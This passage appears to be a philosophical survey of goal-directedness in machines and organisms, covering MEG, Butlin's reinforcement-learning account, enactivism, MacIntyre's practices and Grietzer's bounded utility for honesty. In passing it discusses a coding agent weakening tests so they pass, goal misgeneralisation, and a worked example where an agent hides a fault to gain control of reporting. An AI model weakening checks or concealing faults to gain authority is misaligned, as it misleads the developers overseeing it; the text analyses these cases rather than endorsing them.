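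If we assumed that a mouse with this goal never makes mistakes, a single wrong turn would refute the guess. So MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of competence. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the mouse. When there is just one choice to make, the probability of each option is then proportional to exp(β × expected utility). If β is zero, the mouse chooses at random. As β rises, it chooses the better option more and more reliably. The full formula is:

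MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, U is the utility function, and Π_U is the set of predictions that allows for every level of competence. D is a decision, Pa_D is what directly influences it, such as the mouse's information about the cheese, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system does. The first logarithm is larger when the prediction gives a higher probability to the system's actual choice, and the second is the score for random guessing. The formula adds up the differences over all decisions and uses the prediction in the set that scores highest.

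With two options, the best prediction gives the better option the same probability p with which the system actually picks it, and the formula becomes:

p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, whichever side the cheese is on. Then 0.9 × ln 0.9 is about −0.095, and 0.1 × ln 0.1 is about −0.230. Adding ln 2, which is about 0.693, gives 0.368, or roughly 0.37 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.)

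| How often the system picks the better option | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A simple thermostat receives one of two readings, too cold or too warm, and can turn the heating on or off. If it never makes a mistake, it gets 0.69, the highest possible score for a decision with two options.

### What it means that the thermostat wins

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is following a goal rather than acting at random. A thermostat that is right every time provides more of this evidence per decision than a mouse that sometimes takes the wrong turn. The score doesn't measure the strength of a desire, so the thermostat's higher score doesn't mean that it wants warmth more than the mouse wants cheese.

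The thermostat's maximum possible score is also very small, because the maximum rises with the number of options and the number of decisions. In a chess position with thirty legal moves, the maximum is ln 30, or about 3.4 nats. If the best prediction based on winning gave the move that a program actually made a probability of one in five, compared with one in thirty by chance, that move would contribute ln 6, or about 1.8 nats. The program would be much less predictable than the thermostat but would still score more than twice as much.

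Awkwardly, the measure also gives the maximum score to a system that always picks the worse option, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 with respect to getting it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and say that one could add a minus sign in such cases. Their measure detects that a result is unlikely to be an accident, and always missing the cheese is as unlikely to be one as always finding it.

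MEG's most important limitation is that it compares the goal hypothesis with chance. Nobody thinks thermostats behave at random. The serious alternative is that the thermostat turns the heating on below one temperature and off above another, which predicts its behaviour just as well as the hypothesis that it aims at a warm room. Dennett made a similar point about a lectern. We could say that it wants to stay where it is and believes it is already in the best place, but this predicts nothing we could not already predict. A high score therefore shows that a goal would summarise the behaviour well, but not that we need the goal.

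### Any behaviour fits some goal

Critics often object that we can find a goal for any behaviour. If a recipe book lies on a shelf for ten years, we can give it a utility function that assigns 1 to lying on that shelf and 0 to everything else. If a drunk man staggers home by a peculiar route, we can assign 1 to exactly that route and 0 to everything else. The book and the man are then both perfect maximisers, so the critics conclude that we learn nothing about something by saying that it has a goal.

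The book scores zero under the formula because it has only one option, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The drunk man's route is harder to assess. MacDermott and colleagues concede that any system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score if we allow goals that consist of its own actions. For the same reason, they think it would be uninformative to score a language model by the text it produces. They recommend looking at effects instead, such as whether the man gets home. If he reaches his door no more often than someone walking at random would, there is little evidence that he was trying to.

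An experiment in a small simulated world shows that it matters which effect is treated as the goal. A program had to cross a grid of forty squares to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. MacDermott and colleagues first made the goal area a single square, and the best possible behaviour scored 37.8. When they enlarged the area to four squares, the score for reaching it fell to 18.9, because success was now easier and so was weaker evidence that the program was aiming for the area. But when a neural network searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed at around 35. The program was still heading for the nearest part of the area, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better.

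A second reply appeals to simplicity. The utility function that fits the drunk man's route is as long as a description of the route, so using it makes the description no shorter. Laurent Orseau and colleagues, in *Agents and Devices* (2018), gave simpler utility functions a higher starting probability and then calculated whether a system was more likely to be an agent with a goal or just a device. This addresses the main weakness of comparing goals with chance. For a thermostat, the switching rule and the goal are about equally short, so the goal has little advantage. "It is trying to win" is much shorter than a chess program's code. However, simplicity depends on the language of the description, and someone with no word for checkmate would need a long paragraph to say what the program is trying to do.

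Others emphasise generality. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) holds that a system has agency to the extent that it adapts robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A thermostat does badly by this standard because in direct sunlight it will turn off the heating while the rest of the room gets cold. A chess program may adapt in this way only within chess. Language models work in many more environments, but Ward notes that they may also change their behaviour for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant details in the wording of a request.

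Finally, we can ask what the system would do if its actions had different effects. Suppose an electrician swaps two wires, so that the thermostat's signal for "heat" starts the air conditioning. The thermostat will keep sending the signal as the room gets colder, because the signal depends only on the temperature reading, not on what the signal does. It would still get the maximum MEG score, now for reliably producing the wrong temperature. If someone rearranged the maze, a mouse would probably go wrong a few times and then learn the new way to the cheese. Zachary Kenton and colleagues based a definition of agency on this kind of adaptation. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition depends on which parts of a model we label as the environment's mechanisms, but they agree that changing the situation might help to distinguish true goals from ones that happen to fit the behaviour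 so far.

Together, these replies answer the objection that we can explain anything by inventing a goal for it. Most of the goals we could invent for a recipe book or a drunk man fail once we ask for a short description or vary the circumstances. But no system reaches its end in all circumstances. A mouse, for example, may drown before it does. We still have to decide which changes are fair tests, and this makes having a goal a matter of degree.

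### Choosing between similar goals

It is harder to decide which of several similar goals a system has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a wide margin. We can always add another condition to a goal, and the behaviour we have seen may fit both versions equally well.

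MacDermott and colleagues also imagine a maze without any cheese. The mouse's movements cannot affect whether it gets cheese, so every strategy is equally good, and we cannot distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is not. They prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. That seems right if zero means that this maze provides no evidence about the goal. It would be wrong to infer that the mouse has no interest in cheese, which we could test by putting some in the maze.

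A second mouse also makes behaviour harder to interpret and predict. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing to get the cheese or can't find it because of a poor sense of smell. To predict either mouse, we may have to consider what each expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system. They say a measurement only shows how well a formal model fits the system. They are right that someone has to choose the model, with its options, outcomes and possible goals, but how well the chosen model fits then depends on the system. The speed of a train also depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but a passenger who steps off before the train stops can still be injured. Dennett could therefore accept much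 of their argument and still say that the patterns are real.

The coding agent that weakens a test shows why it can matter in practice which goal we attribute to it. If it usually repairs the code and the test then passes, "it aims at working code" and "it aims at a passing test" predict the same behaviour. The programmer could find out which description predicts better by giving the agent a task in which repairing the code is very difficult and changing the test is easy. If it changes the test, "it aims at a passing test" was the better description. If the result depends on how politely she phrased the request, neither description predicts its behaviour very well, and she may do better to describe the agent in some other way.

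## The view that goals need a learning history or a life to maintain

If goal-directedness is measured by behaviour alone, a thermostat that never makes a mistake scores higher than a mouse that sometimes turns the wrong way. Some philosophers nevertheless think that the mouse has a goal and the thermostat has none. One group's reason is that the mouse learned where to find cheese, whereas an engineer decided when the thermostat would switch. Another group's reason is that the mouse will die if it stops eating, whereas a thermostat's existence doesn't depend on what it does. Both groups can accept that some machines could have goals, but the first would look for them in machines that learn, and the second in machines that must act to keep themselves going.

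### What hearts are for

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan set out a theory of functions based on history in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A trait's proper function is the effect that led natural selection to preserve it, which for a heart is pumping. A heart too diseased to pump still has this function because it has the same ancestry as healthy hearts. A thing can also have a function it rarely performs, as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs even though most never reach one. Searle thought that observers assign functions, but on Millikan's theory hearts had the function of pumping before anyone observed them.

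The theory also covers new situations. Millikan imagined a chameleon that, unlike real ones, matches whatever it sits on. If it sits on a tartan rug and turns tartan, the pattern has the function of hiding it there, even though no earlier chameleon turned tartan. Millikan calls this a derived function. Tools can get derived functions from their makers' intentions, so a thermostat has a proper function just as a heart does. But a function of any kind is not enough to give the thermostat a goal.

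### What the bird learned

Fred Dretske thought the missing requirement was learning. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) illustrates his theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at a few pellets while exploring, likes the taste, and forms a connection between that state and pecking. The connection forms partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would not have reliably led to food. Dretske concluded that the state now represents red pellets, and that a simple thought about pellets governs the bird's pecking. He regarded such behaviour as action.

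Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a switch, which turns on the heating. The thermostat never learned to use the strip, because an engineer who knew how the metal behaves put it there. Dretske discussed a similar case, the scarlet gilia, a plant that changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer. Something in the plant must register the season, but no individual plant learned to respond to that signal.

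Dennett asked why learning should matter, since evolution and design can also connect a signal with a response. Butlin is not satisfied with the reply that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents. He suggests that an agent also needs some independence from what its designers knew. A bird could find out that red pellets have gone bad and switch to green ones, while a thermostat can only follow its engineer's rule. Butlin admits that this requirement needs a fuller defence.

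Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible. He thought that intelligence had to come from learning, and that nothing artificial could come from learning. Butlin finds this surprising because, in a book five years earlier, Dretske had mentioned artificial networks that learn.

### From rewards to goals

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, learned from labelled pictures to sort images into a thousand categories, through the same kind of adjustment that teaches a language model to predict the next word. Activity patterns that occurred with pictures of pandas came to cause the answer "panda" because they occurred with those pictures. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it does not seem to be pursuing anything.

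Butlin attributes this to AlexNet's supervised learning, in which the feedback contains the correct answer for each picture and the network's answer does not affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, which DeepMind used to train a program on Atari games, the feedback is only a reward, which measures how good the last move was without revealing what the best move would have been. Each move also affects the situation the program faces next. To do well over a whole game, the program has to learn moves that score no points immediately but make later points possible.

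The Atari program used a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate to reduce this error:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

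Suppose a game starts with two doors. The left-hand door leads to one coin and the end of the game. The right-hand door leads to an empty corridor with a chest of ten coins at the end. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects half of the error each time. When it first tries the right-hand door, it gets nothing, so its estimate for that door stays at zero. It then opens the chest, and its estimate for doing so rises to 5. The next time it goes through the right-hand door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5, and the estimate for the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the left-hand door can never exceed 1. The program now rates the right-hand door higher because it leads to the chest, even though going through the door yields no coins itself.

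Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. He connects it with the idea, which Millikan shares, that an item's history can set standards for it. Natural selection preserves traits whose effects helped organisms to reproduce, and learning preserves settings whose effects brought good feedback. Both processes can give functions to parts of a system. But reinforcement learning also lets us explain a whole system's series of moves by how they tend to increase its reward. Butlin says that a system whose outputs can be explained this way has a goal and is an agent in a minimal sense, though he does not claim that it has the goal in mind.

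Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* also treats reinforcement learning as the basis for agency in artificial systems. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* is more doubtful. It rates as "Not strong evidence" one reason for expecting this training to produce agents, which is that a program's current behaviour often affects what it will learn from next.

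On Butlin's account, whether a program is an agent depends more on its past than on its present abilities. If engineers stop the training and freeze the settings, the program is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. A program that gets a complete model of its surroundings from a programmer and calculates the best plan is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. A network that learns to imitate a reinforcement learner by supervised learning is not an agent either, even if it makes exactly the same moves. Butlin also accepts that "swampman", an exact replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first, although it would presumably act like one.

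Developers now routinely create imitators of this kind through distillation, in which they train a small language model on the worked answers of a large one. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, report that DeepSeek generated about 800,000 chains of reasoning for this purpose. On Butlin's account, the large model could be an agent because it learned from rewards, while the small one is not, even if both solve a problem in the same way. A follower of Millikan might disagree, since the small model has its habits because they worked for the large one, just as we have hearts because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood. Butlin would answer that the small model's own training takes no account of what its outputs lead to. This difference does little to help a programmer predict what the two models will do.

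### Language models and rewards

A language model that has only learned to predict the next word is not an agent on Butlin's account. During that training, its outputs do not affect its later inputs, so it cannot learn to choose a word for what it makes possible later.

According to the course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin's later paper "The agency in language agents" treats a chatbot that hasn't been trained on rewards as a borderline case of an agent. Butlin accepts that a chatbot trained on human ratings is an agent, but his reservation is that the ratings apply to single answers instead of whole conversations. Such a chatbot could learn to begin an answer in a way that leads to a good ending, but it would have less opportunity to learn that asking a question now will improve an answer three turns later.

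Butlin is more confident about systems that add memory, explicit goals and reflection to a language model. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put twenty-five such simulated characters in a virtual town. One of them, with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited others, collected suggestions and coordinated the event. Butlin considers these characters agents. He finds Reflexion the clearest case, because it evaluates its own attempts so it can do better next time. A coding agent also fits his account well if its developers rewarded it for the final result of many steps, since a step such as opening a file then brings no reward in itself.

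But Butlin denies that having a goal is enough to have a desire. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he can, though he sees no value in doing so. Intuitively, this compulsion gives him no reason to turn on radios. Butlin therefore holds that a desire must play a part in practical reasoning and must come from a process that tends to make a system's desires fit together. The characters in the virtual town fail the second requirement, because their designers fixed their goals and they reflect only on their memories. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini think that such systems plausibly have desires already, and that anyone who adds requirements has to justify them.

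### Who chose the reward

Fourie regards maximising reward as an end imposed on a program from outside, as a bed's end is, because engineers decide what the program is rewarded for. Dennett's comparison between people and the robot that guards a sleeper applies here too, since mice did not choose what tastes good to them either.

Engineers can want something from a program without deciding what it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that a thing has no mental states if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. This rules out mental states in a marionette, whose puppeteer intends each movement, but not in a program whose engineers don't know which door it will choose. A thermostat is closer to the marionette, since its engineer knew when it would turn on the heating.

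Fourie mentions research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent but pursues a different end from the one its training rewarded. If the chest always stood beside a red lamp during training, the program might head for a red lamp even when the chest is elsewhere. The engineers did not give it that end, so this case counts against the objection that a program's ends are always those of its engineers.

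This case is also awkward for the historical account, because going to the chest and going to the lamp brought the same rewards during training. Philosophers of biology have a similar problem with frogs, which snap at anything small, dark and moving. Millikan says that the snapping is for catching food, because only food kept frogs' ancestors alive. By the same reasoning, the program's goal is to get the coins, and it makes a mistake when it goes to a lamp without a chest. That may be the right account of the program's past, but the better prediction is that it will go to the lamp next.

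A learning history can help identify an artefact's goal, as with the coding agent that weakens a test. Suppose its training rewarded it whenever the tests passed, including when it had altered them. Its developers may have wanted working code, but its learning history supports "passing tests" as its goal. Weakening the test would then be bad programming, but it would not be a failure by the standard established in training.

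### Parts that produce one another

Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) contains an older way of distinguishing the mouse from the thermostat. In a watch, one wheel moves another but does not make it, and the watch cannot replace a missing wheel. A tree grows its own leaves, which keep it alive, so repeatedly stripping them will kill it. Kant called a thing like the tree a natural purpose, because its parts exist for the sake of one another, as a watch's parts do, and also produce one another. He thought we have to treat organisms as purposes in order to study them, but he did not think this lets us know that nature has purposes.

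In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Hans Jonas contrasted an animal's food with an engine's fuel. Petrol passes through an engine without becoming part of it, but an animal uses food to rebuild its own body and exists only as long as it keeps doing so. Jonas thought that this need gives even the simplest organism a concern with its own existence. He denied that torpedoes and thermostats have purposes because nothing is at stake for them.

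Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde turned this line of thought into a definition in their 2009 paper "Defining Agency". They are enactivists, who explain minds through the activity of living bodies in their surroundings. As Barandiaran and Almendros present the definition, an agent must meet three conditions. The first is individuality, meaning that the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings. The second is normativity, meaning that staying in existence sets standards by which some things are good for the system and others bad. The third is interactional asymmetry, meaning that the system itself adjusts its dealings with its surroundings according to those standards.

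A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism produces its parts and the membrane around them, which makes sugar good for it and poison bad for it, and it moves towards the sugar by its own activity. The third condition excludes cases such as a nurse washing and feeding a patient, which is good for him but is not something he does. A thermostat fails the first two conditions, because a factory made it and a cold room does it no harm. A candle flame comes closer to meeting the conditions, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it does nothing to find more wax when the candle runs low.

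### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to language models. They concede that the models could count as agents if minds were information processors, but they reject that theory. On individuality, they find it hard to say whether the system is the text, the network that transforms the text, or the hardware, and none of these sustains itself. On normativity, they say that a language model doesn't risk falling apart if it does badly, and that people define the errors its training reduces. It partly meets the asymmetry condition. A prompt starts it off, but each word it produces affects the next, and the software that turns it into an agent gives it more influence over its own inputs.

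Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. The models' output has the structure of purposeful writing because people with purposes wrote the text the models learned from. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks".

They write that a language model never "realizes" its mistakes unless someone prompts it to, but this is out of date. Models that reason at length before answering now often correct themselves partway through, and a coding agent revises its work when a test fails. This would not change their conclusion, because their first two conditions concern whether a system maintains itself, not how well it performs. For the same reason, we can infer very little from their conclusion about what these systems can do.

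The biologist Johannes Jaeger made a related argument in 2024, describing artificial intelligence as "algorithmic mimicry". He argued that organisms manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while an algorithm gets its target from someone else. He also argued that organisms live in a large world of mostly ill-defined problems, whereas algorithms work on well-defined ones. The second argument is about abilities, so it can be tested against evidence. A request to "sort out the failing tests" in an unfamiliar program is fairly ill-defined, and coding agents can sometimes deal with it. The word "mimicry" also fits a language model that learned from human writing better than it fits a chess program that learned only by playing against itself.

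### Robots that recharge and programs that breed

In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, which he called tortoises, that could return to a hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. Robot vacuum cleaners do something similar today. Such a robot seems to look after itself, but it maintains only its charge, and people maintain the rest of it. A flat battery does not make it fall apart, and if someone plugs it in a year later, it will carry on cleaning.

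Newer robots come a little closer. In 2025, Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues described "robot metabolism", in which robots made of magnetic bars grow by attaching more bars to themselves. The bars still come from a workshop. But if a robot made its own bars out of scrap, decayed whenever it stopped doing so, and looked for scrap in time to prevent this, an enactivist would have good reason to say that it had goals. The three conditions do not require an agent to be made of living cells.

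Evolving software raises a different problem. In the ecologist Thomas Ray's Tierra, a simulation from around 1990, short programs copied themselves in a computer's memory, with occasional errors. The first program had eighty instructions. Parasites with only forty-five soon appeared, which lacked copying instructions of their own and used their neighbours'. Nobody had designed them. On Millikan's theory, the parasites' instructions can have proper functions, because they spread through their effects. But no single parasite learned anything, so it is doubtful that any had a goal in Butlin's sense. The parasites did not maintain themselves either, since the computer preserved them until another routine deleted them.

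The verdicts would be reversed for a synthetic cell. If chemists assembled one from bottled ingredients, and it fed itself, repaired its membrane and swam towards sugar, an enactivist would say it had goals from the start, even though people had made it. On the historical accounts, it would at first have no goals or proper functions of its own, because it had not learned or inherited anything.

### Why staying alive should be the only source of goals

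Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die. If all goals come from self-maintenance, it is hard to say what the salmon are trying to achieve. Similarly, Butlin argues in the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that some pleasant and unpleasant experiences concern outside events such as reproduction, and that a non-living system could replicate the internal processes behind these experiences. If so, it is not clear why goals should require a living body.

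Barandiaran and Almendros recognise a second kind of self-maintenance besides keeping the body alive. On their view, a person is also a network of habits that sustains itself through her actions. A philosopher struggles over a sentence partly because writing well is part of who she is. This could also explain a hunger striker, who maintains her identity as a campaigner while her body wastes away.

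The second kind makes it harder to exclude machines, however, because habits need not involve metabolism. A coding agent that keeps notes on how it works, follows them and revises them as it goes would have something like a self-sustaining set of habits. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the agent would not care if someone deleted the notes. But their theory is supposed to explain where caring comes from, so they can't simply assume that the agent doesn't care. The theory also risks becoming trivial, because if anything a person cares about can count as part of the self she maintains, every goal is self-maintenance by definition.

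Other proposals change the requirement. *Desire homuncularism*, a talk abstract, suggests that complex desires must be built from simpler ones, which the Go program AlphaGo and perhaps language models lack. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to model the outcomes its actions would have. It requires neither a particular history nor a life, and allows for artificial agents. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle object to treating agency purely as a property of an individual, as both Butlin and the enactivists do.

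### Verdicts on the four cases

| Case | Does it have a goal on Butlin's account? | Does it have a goal on the enactive account? |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe book | No, it learns nothing | No, it does not maintain itself |
| Thermostat | No, an engineer fixed its responses | No, a cold room does it no harm |
| Chess program with hand-written rules | No, it plans but has not learned | No, losing does not threaten its existence |
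| Chess program that learned by playing itself | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| Coding agent trained by reward over many steps | Yes | No, though it partly directs its own activity |

The chess programs that Dennett discussed in 1971 searched through possible moves using rules that programmers had written. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, also searches ahead, but it learned to evaluate positions from the results of games against itself. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners that search ahead with a model of their surroundings are capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons". AlphaZero could therefore come close to the stricter philosophical standard for agency, while an older program would not even be a minimal agent, though it might make the same move and its opponent would have to prepare for the same attack.

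The two accounts differ most clearly over the coding agent, although their supporters can agree about how it works. The agent learned from rewards, and it will not decay if the test keeps failing. A developer who wants to know why it weakened the test would need to know what its training rewarded, and its lack of a metabolism wouldn't help explain that. But the training records won't tell her whether stopping the agent halfway through the task would be bad for it. On Jonas's view it would not be, because the agent has nothing to lose.

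## Goods that can be realised only inside a practice

Cyberneticists, enactivists and Butlin disagree about which things have goals, but they all look for a goal to decide whether something is an agent. A tradition in ethics that goes back to Aristotle puts less weight on goals. On this view, someone who only wants a certain result, and would use any means to get it, acts less fully than someone engaged in a practice such as chess, painting or mathematics, where what people want can't be separated from how they go about it.

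### Playing chess for sweets

MacIntyre (1981), in *The Nature of the Virtues*, imagines teaching chess to a very intelligent seven-year-old who badly wants sweets but has no particular wish to learn the game. He promises her sweets for playing once a week and more if she wins, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. As long as she only wants the sweets, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes that she will eventually come to value what chess itself offers, such as its special kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. Once she does, she will be defeating herself rather than him if she cheats.

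MacIntyre calls the sweets a child gets for playing chess an external good, like the money and fame adults can get from the game. There is always another way to get such goods, and usually the more one person has, the less there is for others. The internal goods of chess are available only to people who play chess or a game very like it. MacIntyre thinks we can describe these goods only with examples from such games, and that people without the relevant experience can't judge them. Achieving them also benefits other people in the practice. For example, when W. G. Grace found a new way of batting, everyone who cared about cricket gained something.

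MacIntyre defines a practice as a coherent, complex, socially established and cooperative human activity with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people realise the activity's internal goods, and over time they extend both their abilities and their understanding of what the activity is for. MacIntyre counts chess, farming and architecture as practices, but not noughts and crosses, planting turnips or bricklaying. Sociologists who study practices use the word much more broadly and would include doing the laundry. In MacIntyre's usage, people realise an internal good by achieving it in their own activity. A bank that sponsors a chess tournament helps to cause some good chess, but it doesn't realise the internal goods that the players realise by playing.

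Portrait painting, MacIntyre's longest example, has two kinds of internal good. One is the excellence of the work, both in the picture and in the way the artist paints it. The other is the good of living part of one's life as a painter. Ideas of excellence also change over time. Medieval painters of saints were not trying to show what Saint Peter had looked like, while some fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters recorded the lines around a sitter's mouth. MacIntyre thinks Rembrandt then turned the realistic portrait into a new kind of icon, which nobody had been able to conceive before. If so, no earlier painter could have made that achievement her goal and worked out the steps towards it.

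A beginner therefore has to accept standards that she doesn't yet understand. Someone who won't believe that others know better when to throw a fastball will never learn to pitch. MacIntyre thinks that practices require honesty about one's own faults, courage to take risks, and fairness towards other practitioners. Practices also need institutions, such as chess clubs and hospitals, which have to raise money and hand out status. These institutions can endanger the practices they support by putting money first.

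### Activities that nobody can do for you

The American philosopher Talbot Brewer is interested in how someone can be drawn to an activity before she understands what is good about it. A blues singer tries a line, hears that it isn't quite right, and tries again. She couldn't have said beforehand what she was listening for, and she finds out by singing. Brewer calls such activities dialectical, because doing them gradually makes their point clearer. A review of his book *The Retrieval of Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that he thinks philosophy works the same way. He criticises modern moral theories for relying on a "world-making conception of agency", in which acting means trying to bring about some state of the world. A parent who always thought this way would attend to the adult she hoped to produce and overlook the child in front of her.

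Brewer (2011), in *Talbot Brewer Responds*, applies the same idea to theoretical reflection. He thinks such reflection aims at an active understanding of the world and our place in it, and that knowing even a large number of true propositions can be trivial. Someone who counted the letters in every book in a library would learn many truths but understand hardly anything new.

Researchers in human-computer interaction have used Brewer's idea to argue that a computer's output cannot replace a dialectical activity. Computers turn inputs into outputs, which makes them excellent means to any result someone can specify, but the value of a dialectical activity lies in engaging in it oneself. If a mother has a chatbot write a speech for her daughter's graduation, she may get a better speech than she would have written, but she hasn't searched for the words for what she feels. Computers can still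 help indirectly, for instance by doing chores that would have taken up her afternoon.

The point about the speech is right, but it applies to human speechwriters as well as computers. The mother would have missed the same thing if she had hired a person, even one completely absorbed in the work. The argument therefore shows that a machine can't engage in a practice on someone's behalf, but leaves open whether it could engage in one itself. Describing computers as turning inputs into outputs doesn't settle this either, since Russell and Norvig's function from percepts to actions describes people's behaviour too.

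Machines can also affect internal goods without anyone handing the activity over to them. The Go champion Lee Sedol lost four of five games to the program AlphaGo in 2016, and in 2024 he said he had retired because he could no longer enjoy the game. He could still play as well as before, but perhaps part of what he had loved was looking for moves better than any yet played, and he no longer expected to find them.

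### Promoting mathematics mathematically

*After Orthogonality* (Grietzer, 2026) applies MacIntyre's idea of a practice to AI. The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Grietzer argues that rational people don't have final goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't have them either. He means goals to which actions are only a means. If a goal is whatever someone acts for the sake of, then an activity can also be a goal, and the people he describes have many goals.

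Grietzer begins with a puzzle about what people are trying to achieve when they live well. Suppose a novelist revises a chapter. If revising matters only for its own sake, it becomes a ritual, and it is hard to see why she cares whether the book gets better. If it matters only for what it leads to, we have to say what that is, and it is hard to know where to find the good of being a novelist if not in working on novels. Grietzer's solution is that she is trying to do excellent work in something that will continue. His formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician, for example, promotes mathematics mathematically, by doing good mathematics rather than by bribing journal editors. An earlier post, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, calls such values "praxis-based" and gives promoting peace peacefully as one example.

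Grietzer's main evidence comes from an essay by the mathematician Terence Tao about what makes mathematics good. Tao lists many qualities, such as elegant proofs, clear explanations and strong theorems, and notes that a piece of work may have some without the others. Yet he finds it remarkable that work that is good in one way tends to lead to work that is good in other ways. He thinks the best work belongs to a larger story that leads to further good mathematics. Descartes' use of equations to describe curves is a plausible example. It solved some old problems in geometry and let later mathematicians pose problems that nobody had thought of.

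Grietzer thinks it misrepresents how people reason about values to separate Tao's account into a list of valuable results and a theory about how to get more of them, as someone who thinks in terms of final goals probably would. If freedom turns out to make people richer, healthier and longer-lived, Grietzer thinks these connections help to show that freedom is worth caring about in itself, whereas a goal-pursuer may begin to suspect that it is valuable only as a means. He points out that people who defend quantum physics often mention its uses in technology without meaning that only those uses matter. Such connections can't be enough by themselves, since money also helps people get most other good things, including more money, and few people think it is valuable in itself. Grietzer does say that the conditions he takes from Tao are necessary but not sufficient.

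Grietzer's most important condition is that excellence must tend to cause more excellence. The most excellent mathematics a mathematician could do should also be roughly the best at bringing about excellent mathematics in future. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition, and he thinks that "mathematical excellence" would not refer to anything if the condition failed. The match needn't be perfect, so rare exceptions are allowed. For example, if a billionaire promised to give a hundred billion dollars to research as soon as the distinguished mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, the long division would do more for mathematics than Lurie's best theorem.

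### A rule for honesty

People can do almost anything honestly or dishonestly, so honesty, unlike mathematics, has no subject matter of its own. Grietzer still treats it as a practice, because someone devoted to honesty wants there to be more of it and pursues that aim honestly. He thinks giving an AI system a quality like honesty as a goal would be dangerous. A system that wanted to be as transparent as possible over its lifetime might deceive its developers now to stop them from making it less transparent later.

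Grietzer's alternative is to rate each action for the quality in question and add together two terms. For honesty, this gives:

U(a) = f(h(a)) + g(H(a))

Here h(a) is the honesty of action a, and H(a) is the total honesty expected from the agent's later actions if it does a. Both f and g have an upper limit, and the limit for g is lower. Grietzer suggests that a fuller version would add a third term for the honesty of other agents.

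He gives no numbers, so suppose h runs from 0 to 1, f is 10h, and g is 3H/(H + 100), which approaches 3 as H increases. A coding agent discovers that a change it made yesterday has broken a feature. It can report the fault in full. It can send a slightly less complete report and use the saved time to build a log that will make its later reports more accurate. Or it can hide the fault so that the company puts it in charge of all reporting, a role in which it expects to write a million honest reports.

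| Option | Honesty now | Expected later honesty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report in full | 1.00 | 100 | 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 |
| Report briefly and build the log | 0.95 | 300 | 9.5 + 2.25 = 11.75 |
| Hide the fault | 0.10 | 1,000,000 | 1 + 3.0 = 4.0 |

An agent that maximised total honesty would hide the fault, since a million honest reports outweigh one lie, but an agent that follows Grietzer's rule builds the log. It gives up a little honesty now for much more later, but no amount of later honesty could justify the lie, because the second term can never add more than 3. This depends on g having a low enough limit. If the limit were 40, hiding the fault would score higher, by 41.0 to 39.5.

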